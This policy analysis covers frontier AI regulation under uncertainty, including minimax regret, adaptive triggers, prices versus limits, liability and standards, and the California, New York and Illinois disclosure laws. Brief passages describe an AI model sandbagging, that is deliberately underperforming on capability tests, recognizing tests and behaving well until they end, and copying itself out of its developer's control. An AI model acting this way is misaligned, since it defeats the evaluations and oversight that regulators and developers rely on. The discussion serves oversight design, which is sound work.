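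RDM doesn't specify how to weigh the results. One way is minimax regret, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies to climate policy. The researchers evaluated candidate policies in 100 states of the world that differed in model structure, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Accounting for disagreement between models led to faster emission cuts, so uncertainty is not necessarily a reason to delay.

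The parties may also accept a policy that does slightly worse in most futures in order to avoid disaster in a few, a value judgment that modeling cannot settle. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, officials and the public to work through such trade-offs together. He believes prediction-based methods can undermine trust when surprises are certain. His proposal may be too optimistic for frontier AI, because a joint exercise could give the companies considerable influence over which futures the model includes.

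### Adaptive pathways

A policy can also change depending on how the future turns out. In Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that planners have used mostly for floods and water supply, a government maps possible sequences of actions and the points where it could switch between them. It chooses what to do first, decides which measurements to watch, and sets in advance the levels at which it will change course.

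Auckland Council describes how this works as the sea rises. Floods become more frequent, and once their frequency passes an agreed trigger, the council has to take further action or switch to another path. The trigger comes well before the threshold for serious damage, because building defenses or moving houses takes time.

The measurements are called signposts. For frontier AI they might include results on tests developers have never seen, the length of tasks a model can complete alone, and the number of serious incidents. A government following the triggered mix would begin with disclosure and funded evaluators. It would stay on that path unless the signposts reached the trigger, at which point its dormant powers would take effect. If those proved too weak, it could change to full licensing. The map should also include routes back to lighter rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025)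 recommends that AI policies include, from the start, ways to revise them and roll them back, so that removing a rule does not take exceptional political effort.

Some first steps close off later ones. An agency that hires no inspectors now can't switch next month to a path that needs inspections. A pathway map shows these dependencies, which helps identify cheap steps that keep later options open.

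The trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If a measured capability doubles every *d* months, becomes dangerous at level *H*, and the government needs *τ* months to decide and act, the trigger should be no higher than

$$T = H \cdot 2^{-\tau/d}$$

With a doubling time of three months and a response time of six months, the government has to act at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to six weeks, the trigger has to drop to one sixteenth, so a regulator who sets the trigger correctly but never updates it may act too late. If the trigger is set very low, however, many harmless models will cross it. Sea level rise, by contrast, generally gives planners years to respond.

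The formula also assumes that someone knows *H* and can measure the capability. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" for roughly this reason. They note that AI passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy, and that people dispute what a milestone means even as it happens. They add that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They therefore want triggers that start a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

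Their history is weaker evidence against binding triggers than it seems, since no law attached any consequence to passing an examination. The measurement problem is more serious. METR's work at Anthropic showed that two honest observers with the same internal data could disagree about whether AI had automated half of a company's research. A reassessment can account for this ambiguity, but it also gives companies and officials a chance to delay, and the point of a trigger was to save time. A reasonable compromise is to let a trigger automatically start modest, reversible measures, such as more frequent testing, and leave drastic ones to officials. How to set actual AI thresholds is a question for the design of binding rules.

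Different policies also need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can demonstrably do, since a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells access to it. They would base help for workers on observed effects such as job losses, but build the programs beforehand. They think support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is costly.

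### How far have these methods reached AI policy?

So far, most work on AI has used these methods to make arguments or propose studies. Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of a frontier AI law, with a tested model, thousands of futures and a revised policy.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes the most direct case for RDM. The paper finds that developers' safety frameworks contain adaptive triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all named levels of risk at which their own safeguards tighten. However, each company's triggers concern only its own models and treat each type of hazard separately. Mengesha's example of a case they would miss is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. It isn't clear what the developer, the cloud provider and the government should each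 do then, and they might first discuss it during the emergency.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organizations that each expect the other to shut a system down. Organizations with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the conditions named in its plan occurred.

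Mengesha supports the idea with precedents from nuclear safety, pandemics and infrastructure, and with experiments on climate cooperation. In those experiments, players' contributions to preventing a disaster collapsed when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it, even though they all preferred to cooperate. The evidence shows why uncertainty is a problem but doesn't test the registry. Companies would also have reason to file vague plans, because precise ones would limit their freedom and reveal their thinking to competitors. Still, the registry would help analysts simulate how a mix performs in a crisis. They have to assume how each organization will respond, and filed plans, which they now lack, would be a better basis for those assumptions than guesswork.

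Sarma and colleagues assess robustness without a simulation. They separate investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected technical route from policies that make sense only on one schedule. The robust investments are technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, systems for tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

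This is a helpful way to sort a list of tools, and it supports the evaluators in the triggered mix. It is less helpful for deciding whether to license, because a policy that depends on one timeline may also be the only one that prevents the worst outcome on that timeline. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations might not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They wrote before the forecasts of fall 2026, which make that exception much more important. They also warn against the reverse error of using remote catastrophes to justify almost any spending on precaution.

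*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) runs a smaller-scale test, holding fixed all the rules that apply to AI at a university and testing them against increasingly capable AI systems until they no longer give an adequate answer. The researchers record each point where the rules fail and the kind of failure, with evidence that others can check. They judge adequacy by reading documents against set criteria, so the results show gaps in written rules but not how people would behave. A legislature could test an AI bill in the same way with fairly little effort, by asking which section would apply if a model did most of its developer's research or if a rival published equivalent weights.

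RAND has also studied behavior directly. Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises, drawn from nine crisis scenarios, in which policymakers, technologists and business leaders had to respond to advanced AI. The exercises cover far fewer futures than a computer model can, but they can reveal hesitation and confusion that a model would omit unless someone had thought to include them.

Other researchers have proposed larger simulations. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a laboratory in which simulated companies and other actors respond to combinations of rules, to show analysts which rules strengthen one another and which backfire. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would pair a similar model with a search for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios. It sketches applications to fairness and existential risk, but describes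 them as rough and preliminary. Either system would be difficult to build because there is no record of how governments and companies behave when AI automates AI research, whereas flood modelers can check their equations against past floods.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes the alternative approach, modelling competing AI developers with explicit probabilities of catastrophe. The probability is 75 percent when three developers race and 6 percent when they coordinate. If coordination can delay the period of rapid takeoff by at most 12 months, even the best common plan leaves the risk at 47 percent. Doubling the length of that period at full speed, from 18 to 36 months, and refitting the model changes the risk to 4 percent with unrestricted coordination and 43 percent with the 12-month limit.

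The ranking stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring. But the refitted model still used fixed risks of 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent after a 12-month pause at the start. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 2 percent learns little from this test. An RDM study would vary those two numbers more widely than any others, because people disagree about them most, and would look for the values at which coordination stops being worthwhile.

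### Whoever chooses the futures influences the answer

Choosing a mix without probabilities still requires judgment about which futures to include. If the government in the worked example dropped sudden harm as too speculative, the largest regret of the triggered mix would fall from 20 to 3, and licensing would lose by a wide margin. Excluding a future has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but it attracts less attention. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

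They also prove that when a planner sets *n* continuous quantities, such as the capacity of *n* power lines, and the costs are suitably well behaved, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer, however many the planner has listed. The theorem doesn't cover a choice from a short list of mixes, but the worked example behaves similarly. Licensing has its largest regret under slow progress, and the triggered mix has its largest under sudden harm, so the future with early warnings doesn't affect the choice between them. For example, the loss from licensing in that future could rise from 22 to 30 without changing the choice.

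Scenario writers have to use their own judgment too. The think tank CFG built its AI scenarios from an initial list of 25 parameters, which its staff chose through experience and several rounds of discussion. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the team had to keep revising the scenarios as AI developed. Even in climate economics, where researchers have refined a standard model called DICE since 1992, the results depend heavily on what the modelers include. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) cites a study in which adding five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, raised the estimated cost of a ton of carbon nearly eightfold.

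Running thousands of futures reduces this problem because nobody has to pick three, but a model can still vary only the factors that somebody built into it. A government can at least let critics of the policy add their own futures, and it can publish how the choice changes when each one is left out.

### Options nobody would choose can change the result

A policy's regret is measured against the best policy on the list in each scenario, so adding a policy can change the winner. Suppose a lobby group asks the government to consider subsidizing AI development with no safety rules. The subsidy's loss is −3 (a net gain) if progress is slow, 60 with early warnings and 150 with sudden harm. Its largest regret is 110, so the government would never adopt it. But it has the lowest loss on the list if progress is slow, which raises the largest regret of licensing from 18 to 23. The triggered mix now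 wins because its largest regret is still 20.

Adding an option can change which of the existing policies minimax regret selects. Most people would find this strange, like a diner switching from fish to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also serves a soup they don't want. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a policy is strictly the best in at least one future, someone can always invent an extra option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. Companies bidding for public projects could exploit this, and so could a company or campaign group that gets an extreme proposal onto a regulator's list.

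A government can reduce the risk that adding an option changes which of the others ranks best by deciding which options are feasible before it calculates anything. It can then remove one option at a time to check whether the winner changes. It can also measure regret against the median option instead of the best, which makes the result much less sensitive to a single extreme proposal. Ordinary expected loss avoids the problem because a new option leaves the scores of the others unchanged.

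### Are rough probabilities better than none?

The main argument for using probabilities comes from Savage himself, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if they had assigned a probability to every future. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any continuous rule that is based on regrets and unaffected by irrelevant options amounts to minimizing expected loss under some set of probabilities. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that other reasonable-looking conditions, such as a set of eight by the economist Jörg Stoye, lead to their rule instead. But they have to accept that irrelevant options can sometimes affect the choice.

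In the worked example, agreed probabilities would help in choosing a mix. If the probabilities are 60 percent for slow progress, 30 percent for early warnings and 10 percent for sudden harm, the triggered mix has the lowest expected loss at 12.6, compared with 22.6 for licensing and 23.2 for disclosure only. If they are 20, 20 and 60 percent, licensing has the lowest expected loss at 32.4, compared with 39.4 for the triggered mix and 68.4 for disclosure only. The case for licensing therefore depends on believing that sudden harm is quite likely.

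Policymakers can choose a mix without agreed probabilities by calculating how likely each future would have to be for a different mix to have the lowest expected loss. If the probability of sudden harm is below one third, the triggered mix has a lower expected loss than licensing, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. If it is above 43 percent, licensing does better. Disclosure alone is best only if the probability of slow progress is above 90 percent. So two people who put the probability of sudden harm at 5 percent and 30 percent don't need to settle their disagreement if both also doubt that progress will be slow, because they should choose the same mix. It makes sense to calculate these break-even points before commissioning another survey of experts.

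There is also a middle course for people who can agree on something weaker than a number. Anderson and Zachary propose that planners define a set of acceptable probability distributions, 𝒫, and choose the policy with the smallest expected loss or regret under the least favorable one. With regret, the rule is

$$\min_{a} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s p(s)\, R(a,s)$$

This rule is ordinary minimax regret if 𝒫 contains every distribution, and it is the same as minimizing expected loss if 𝒫 contains only one. Suppose the parties agree only that sudden harm is no more likely than fast progress with early warnings. The triggered mix then has a worst expected regret of 10, which occurs when each of those futures has a probability of one half. Licensing still has a worst expected regret of 18, because 𝒫 includes a distribution in which slow progress is certain, and disclosure has one of 44. This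 weak assumption about relative odds is enough to put the triggered mix ahead of licensing, which had won narrowly without it. Someone who expects a dangerous model to hide its abilities until it is too late to respond would reject the assumption and still have good reason to prefer licensing.

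## When do two instruments work better than one?

A second instrument for the same problem has to add enough to justify the burden it creates. Economists have studied when it does, mostly in national planning, pollution control and accident law. Their results apply only partly to frontier AI.

### Tinbergen's rule

An ordinary economic model takes policies as given and calculates their results. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, started with the results a government wants and solved a set of equations for the instrument settings that would produce them. Hitting every target generally requires at least as many independent instruments as targets.

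Suppose a government wants to lower an index of AI accident risk by 10 points without changing small developers' costs. Each notch of strictness in a safety standard lowers risk by 3 points and raises those costs by 2. Each unit of grants for safety testing lowers risk by 1 point and costs by 1. With *x* notches and *y* units of grants, the targets require

$$3x + y = 10, \qquad 2x - y = 0$$

Two notches of the standard and 4 units of grants meet both targets. The standard alone could achieve the full 10 points, but it would raise small developers' costs by almost 7. Adding grants helps because they affect the two targets in different proportions than the standard does. If the government instead added inspections that, like the standard, raised costs by 2 for every 3 points of risk they removed, no combination would meet both targets.

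Tinbergen's rule helps policymakers avoid expecting too much of one tool. For example, a single computing-power threshold has only one setting, so a legislator can't count on it both to catch every dangerous model and to spare every small company. But calculating the right settings requires the government to know how much effect each tool has, and Tinbergen did not expect it to have such knowledge. He wrote in *Problems of planning economic policy* (1998), an essay first published in 1959, that policy design requires "a good deal of intuitive simplification or guesswork".

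In *Beyond the "Tinbergen Rule" in Policy Design* (2013), Pablo del Rio and Michael Howlett think the rule has little use outside the simplest cases. Most policies have several goals, and many involve several governments. When two of a government's tools conflict, experts can often fix the problem by replacing one. When the tools belong to governments with different goals, those governments have to bargain.

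Uncertainty also weakens the rule's other implication, that one tool is enough for one target. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) found that a government unsure how strongly its instruments work should generally use all of them, even if it has only one target. It should do so for much the same reason that people spread their savings over several investments.

Suppose the only goal is to lower risk by 10 points, and the government wants to keep the expected squared miss as small as possible. One unit of a tool lowers risk by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss from using *x* units is then (*x* − 10)² + 0.25*x*². The best choice is 8 units rather than 10, because every extra unit also adds uncertainty, and the expected squared miss is 20. If the government has a second tool of the same kind, whose errors are independent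 of the first one's, it should use about 4.4 units of each, and the expected squared miss falls to about 11. But if both tools always turn out too weak or too strong together, the second one brings no improvement.

### Prices, limits and hybrids

A government can often control something either by putting a price on it, such as a tax on each ton of pollution, or by setting a limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out when each does better. A government that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result either way, but the choice matters when firms' costs differ from what it expected. Firms do the same amount of safety work under a limit whatever it costs, while under a price they do less of it when it costs more.

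Suppose the government charges firms a fixed amount for each unit of safety work they leave out. If the cost of every unit unexpectedly rises by *a*, firms reduce the work by *a*/*C''*, where *C''* is the slope of marginal cost: how fast the cost of one more unit rises as firms do more. This saves money but leaves the public with less protection. Averaged over the possible shocks, the advantage of a price over a limit is

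$$\Delta = \frac{s^2\,(B''+C'')}{2\,C''^2}$$

Here *s*² is the variance of the cost shock. *B''* is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each additional unit of safety normally helps less than the one before. The *C''* in the numerator represents the savings from letting firms adjust, and *B''* represents the loss from not knowing how much protection they will provide. A price is better when *C''* is larger than the absolute value of *B''*.

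With a variance of 4 and a *C''* of 1, a price is better by 1 if *B''* is −0.5, and a limit is better by 4 if *B''* is −3. The second case describes steeply rising harm. When a small shortfall in protection does great damage but a small surplus brings little benefit, the value of another unit drops quickly around the right amount, so the government needs to keep the amount from varying. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines can spare planes more cheaply than others, but offering a price could be disastrous if too few planes appear.

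Some frontier AI risks rise sharply when a safeguard falls slightly short. For example, if a certain level of computer security is just enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, slightly less may give almost no protection. A government would do better to require that level than to charge companies for falling below it. A price or a duty to pay compensation is less risky for harms that grow gradually with use, such as minor errors in a customer-service chatbot.

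The formula also shows why uncertainty about *B''* and *C''* matters. A price can be enormously better than a limit only in a narrow set of conditions, but it can be enormously worse if harm rises very steeply or if marginal cost is nearly flat. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small miscalculation changes firms' behavior a great deal. Weitzman concluded that planners would often prefer limits to avoid very bad mistakes.

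Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in Weitzman's formula because, on average, it hurts price and quantity instruments equally. This holds only if costs and benefits vary independently. If safety work tends to be most expensive when it is most needed, a price leads firms to cut back on it at those times. Frontier AI may well have this problem, since more capable models could be both more dangerous and harder to test. Weitzman's derivation also assumes that cost shocks are small, so for frontier AI the sign of the result is a better guide than its size.

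Weitzman found that prices do relatively better when there are many firms with independent costs, because the firms that can do the work cheaply do more of it. Frontier AI has few firms, and they use similar technology. Extra safety at one company also probably does not make up for a shortfall at another, because thieves can choose the least secure company.

Later work changes the comparison in other ways. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that when pollution crosses borders, each government should still follow the original formula, provided that the uncertainties in different places are independent. Governments that regulate the same few AI companies can't count on that independence. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that regular policy updates can favor limits, because firms that can trade allowances over time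 anticipate the next change. AI developers have no obvious equivalent to trade, but the result still shows that a tool's merits depend on how often the government can adjust it.

A government can combine a price with a limit. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a limit with a maximum and a minimum price. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) reports that this hybrid does better than either tool alone if its settings are well chosen.

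Suppose, for example, that a company must do 10 units of safety work. It may skip units for a charge of 13 each, and the government pays it 7 for each unit above 10. One more unit is worth 20 − *q* to society, where *q* is the amount of work, and costs the company *q* + *a*, where the shock *a* is −6, 0 or 6 with equal probability.

| Cost of safety work | Best amount | Limit of 10 | Price of 10 | Hybrid |
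|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| As expected | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The limit reacts too little to the shocks and the price reacts too much. Each has an average loss of 6, while the hybrid has none. The hybrid avoids losses only because the example has just three possible costs, and with more it would have some losses too. But a hybrid with the best settings can't do worse than a pure limit or a pure price, because each is a special case of it. It becomes a pure limit when the charge is prohibitive and the bonus is zero, and a pure price when both equal 10.

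The charge lets a company pay instead of doing safety work, which is acceptable only if the harm from a shortfall is moderate. For the security of dangerous weights, the charge would have to be so high that no company would choose it, and the hybrid would again be a limit. Christiansen and Smith point out that a permit market needs enough firms to be competitive. Frontier AI probably has too few, although a charge and a bonus can work without trading. Even in pollution control, governments rarely use the more elaborate pricing schemes that economists have designed (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010, *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*).

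Christiansen and Smith give another reason to use two instruments, and it fits AI companies fairly well. In their model, a firm invests in clean equipment before it knows the price of its product, then decides how much to produce. A single emissions tax affects both decisions, and the rate that is right for one is generally wrong for the other. Clean equipment matters most when output is high, which is also when each extra unit of pollution does the most damage, but a flat tax does not rise with the damage. The government can do better by combining the tax with a required technology or an investment subsidy. An AI developer also has to build its security and monitoring systems before it knows how many people will use the model. A rule about those systems and a charge or liability for later harm would each address a different decision.

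### Liability and a safety standard

Liability makes firms pay for harm after they cause it. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares it with a standard that every firm must meet in advance. Liability makes use of what firms know about their own risks, but it is too weak if they can't pay for the harm or if nobody sues them. A standard avoids both problems, but the regulator can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it has to set the same standard for all.

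An invented example with two firms shows why the combination can be best. Each firm can take no care, which leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident, basic care, which costs 2 and lowers the chance to 5 percent, or full care, which costs 4.5 and lowers it to 2 percent. An accident at firm P would cause harm of 60, but P owns only 20. An accident at firm R would cause harm of 200, and R can pay all of it.

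With liability alone, P's expected total is 2 with no care (10 percent of 20) and 3 with basic care, so it takes none. R's expected total is 20 with no care, 12 with basic care and 8.5 with full care, so it takes full care. The table shows the total social cost, which is the cost of care plus all the expected harm, including the part that P can't pay. Without liability, firms do only what the standard requires.

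| Policy | Care at P | Care at R | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | None | None | 26 |
| Liability alone | None | Full | 14.5 |
| Basic standard alone | Basic | Basic | 17 |
| Full-care standard alone | Full | Full | 14.2 |
| Basic standard plus liability | Basic | Full | 13.5 |

The best standard is laxer when combined with liability than when used alone. A regulator with only a standard should require full care, because basic care at R would be too dangerous. But full care at P costs 2.5 more than basic care and reduces expected harm by only 1.8. Once liability is in place, R takes full care anyway, so the regulator can relax the standard to suit P.

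This advantage disappears if compliance with the standard protects a firm from lawsuits. R would then take only basic care, and the total would be 17, which is worse than under liability alone. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulation does not give a firm immunity.

The earlier version of the paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), has a larger example, in which firms would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator can use only a standard, it should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms own $80,000 and victims sue after 90 percent of accidents, the best standard alongside liability is only $70, and it affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms own $70,000 and the chance of a suit is 65 percent, the best standard is $76. If they own $60,000 and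 the chance is 50 percent, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing.

Shavell's model leaves out the cost of running each system. Liability has an advantage on this cost because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. In the two-firm example, the mix beats a full-care standard alone by 0.7 and liability alone by 1, so it is worth having only if the courts cost less than 0.7 and the inspectors less than 1.

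A mix of two tools can be the best policy even when the tools are in what del Rio and Howlett call "weak conflict", as they are in this example. On their scale, each tool alone has an effect of 1. Two tools together have synergy if their effect is above 2, and are in weak conflict if it is between 1 and 2. Here, liability alone lowers social cost by 11.5 and the basic standard alone by 9, but together they lower it by only 12.5. Some overlap between tools is normal and does not show that one of them is a mistake, although del Rio and Howlett also recognize strong conflicts, in which one tool reduces the effect of the other.

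### What frontier AI changes

Several assumptions behind the case for a laxer standard don't hold for frontier AI. One is that firms can pay for most of the harm they cause. Suppose R owns only 200, but an accident at R would cause harm of 20,000. Suppose R could also take extreme care, which costs 20 and lowers the chance of an accident to 1 percent. Extreme care would reduce total social cost from 404.5 to 220, but it would raise R's own expected cost from 8.5 to 22, so liability would give R no reason to take it. Even a very rich, insured AI company is in the same position if it could cause a pandemic.

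Courts also need to connect the harm to the firm. Shavell points out that firms can escape liability when harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or is spread over so many people that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. In the two-firm example, R takes full care under the mix only if its chance of having to pay is above about 42 percent. Below that, the regulator should return to the full-care standard. If a criminal uses several models to plan an attack, or runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the chance of proving what any one developer contributed could be far lower, though much depends on how courts decide the first AI lawsuits.

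The chances of an accident are also unknown. Shavell's basic model assumes that every firm knows how much risk each level of care removes. R takes full care only if it believes that doing so brings the chance of an accident below 3.75 percent. A developer that underestimates the danger, or doubts that safety work helps, will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

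A regulator can correct this mistake if it knows more than the firms. In an extension of the larger example, firms expect a hidden part of the harm to be $10,000, but only the regulator knows the true figure. If it is $20,000, the best standard in the mix rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because fear of lawsuits already makes firms too careful. A government might have this advantage if it received incident reports from every developer and secret intelligence about foreign attackers. For the next generation of models, however, the government may be as uncertain as the companies.

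One instrument can be useful mainly because it helps the government set another. For *Better by design* (2013), Taylor, Pollard and colleagues interviewed 33 policymakers at the UK's environment department about how they choose instruments. The researchers concluded that direct regulation was necessary in many areas, but that developing rules jointly with industry might suit new problems, because this approach lets officials gather trusted evidence and refine their objectives. Fourteen of the policymakers mentioned the threat of tougher regulation or enforcement as an influence on companies. These are opinions from one department about environmental policy, and the researchers found little evidence on which instruments work and why. Still, the interviews support pairing an early cooperative scheme with powers that companies expect the government to use.

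The economic models therefore suggest combining a modest standard with liability for ordinary harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for. For catastrophic harm, they suggest that liability adds little, so the standard has to be about as strict as it would be alone.

### Backups and shared blind spots

Governments can use a second policy instrument as a backup, just as engineers often install one even when the main system can do the job. Del Rio and Howlett accept that some redundancy may be an advantage, while other duplication is wasteful. Whether a second instrument is useful depends largely on whether it fails in the same cases as the first.

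Suppose a safety check misses 10 percent of dangerous models. If a second check is equally good and its errors are independent, only 1 percent get past both, and a third check reduces that to 0.1 percent. Now suppose that half of the misses come from a flaw in all the checks. With *n* checks, the chance that a dangerous model passes every one is

$$b + (1-b)\,u^n$$

where *b* is the chance that the model has a feature that fools them all, and *u* is the chance that any one check misses it otherwise. If *b* is 5 percent and *u* is about 5.3 percent, each check by itself still misses 10 percent. But two checks together miss 5.3 percent and three miss 5 percent. However many checks the government adds, the figure will never fall below 5 percent.

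Safeguards for frontier AI can fail together in many ways, so three may protect little better than one. A model that can recognize a test and behave well until it is over may pass the developer's test, an outside auditor's and the government's. If licensing, audit and reporting rules all start at the same amount of computing power, a dangerous model trained with slightly less escapes all of them. Evaluators who depend on the data a company chooses to share may also miss whatever the company has missed.

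A crude second check can therefore be better than a more accurate one that is similar to the first. If the crude check misses 40 percent of dangerous models but its errors are independent of the first check's, the two together miss 4 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the two similar checks. A government choosing a backup check should ask what information it uses, who supplies that information, and how accurate the check is.

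Backups also produce more false alarms. If each of two independent checks wrongly stops 5 percent of safe models, and either can block a release, together they stop almost 10 percent. The government could instead block only models that fail both checks. That would cut wrongful stops to 0.25 percent, but if each check misses 10 percent of dangerous models, 19 percent of them would then get through. For a possible catastrophe, it makes sense to let either check block the release. For minor harms, the delays may do more harm than they prevent.

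Standards and liability work fairly well together because each covers some hazards the other can miss. A standard covers the hazards its drafters thought of, and it works even if no victim could prove a case. Liability can also reach hazards that nobody foresaw, which gives developers a reason to look for them. But both fail when a model does damage that nobody notices or traces back to it, because regulators won't know that the standard needs to change and victims won't know whom to sue.

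## What can information tools reveal, and what do they miss?

Courts and regulators can respond to a harmful model only if somebody notices what it did. Governments use information tools to find out, but these work only if the developer measures the danger, records it and reports it, and an official reads the report. If each of those four steps preserves 80 percent of the important findings, only 41 percent get through. Strengthening one step helps little when another is much weaker. For example, a law that cuts the reporting deadline from weeks to hours achieves little if developers detect only one incident in five.

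### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier AI. John Bailey compares them in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The oldest of them is California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

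- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally.
- Summarize their risk assessments in a public report when they release a new model.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

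A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. The governor first signed it in December 2025, and a negotiated rewrite came in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

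| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
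| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, mainly for risk staff | No section on them | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later Illinois date for frameworks and audits, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the deadlines.

The two older laws set small fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York has the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, these provisions fine only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

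### What a test can show

A capability test shows what a model did under the conditions of the test. The result can greatly understate what the model can do if the testers gave poor instructions, withheld useful software or allowed too few attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, testers who try ten times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of at least one.

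After *n* independent attempts without a success, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent after ten attempts, or about 1 percent after 300, at 95 percent confidence. These limits apply outside the test only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. If it recognizes the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, more attempts won't help. Testers can look for sandbagging by training the model further on the task or examining its internal workings, but finding no hidden ability doesn't prove there is none.

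The state laws require large developers to summarize their assessments and results, but do not specify the number of attempts, the tools a model gets or the effort testers must make to draw out its abilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. A disclosure rule could at least require developers to report the number of attempts and the tools. Without those details, a report that a model failed a test might mean that the model is harmless or that testers made little effort to draw out its abilities.

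### Promises that a company writes for itself

California's SB 53 makes a safety framework binding on the company that wrote it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises ten kinds of tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises three and runs three has complied. New York's law may reduce this problem because it gives a new office power to make rules and requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", whereas SB 53 only requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject.

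A company can also change its framework and has 30 days afterwards to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could release a model under a weaker version before the public learns of the change. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it explains the redaction and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The law prohibits materially false statements but allows honest and reasonable mistakes, so a company that underestimates a danger because its tests are weak may still be complying.

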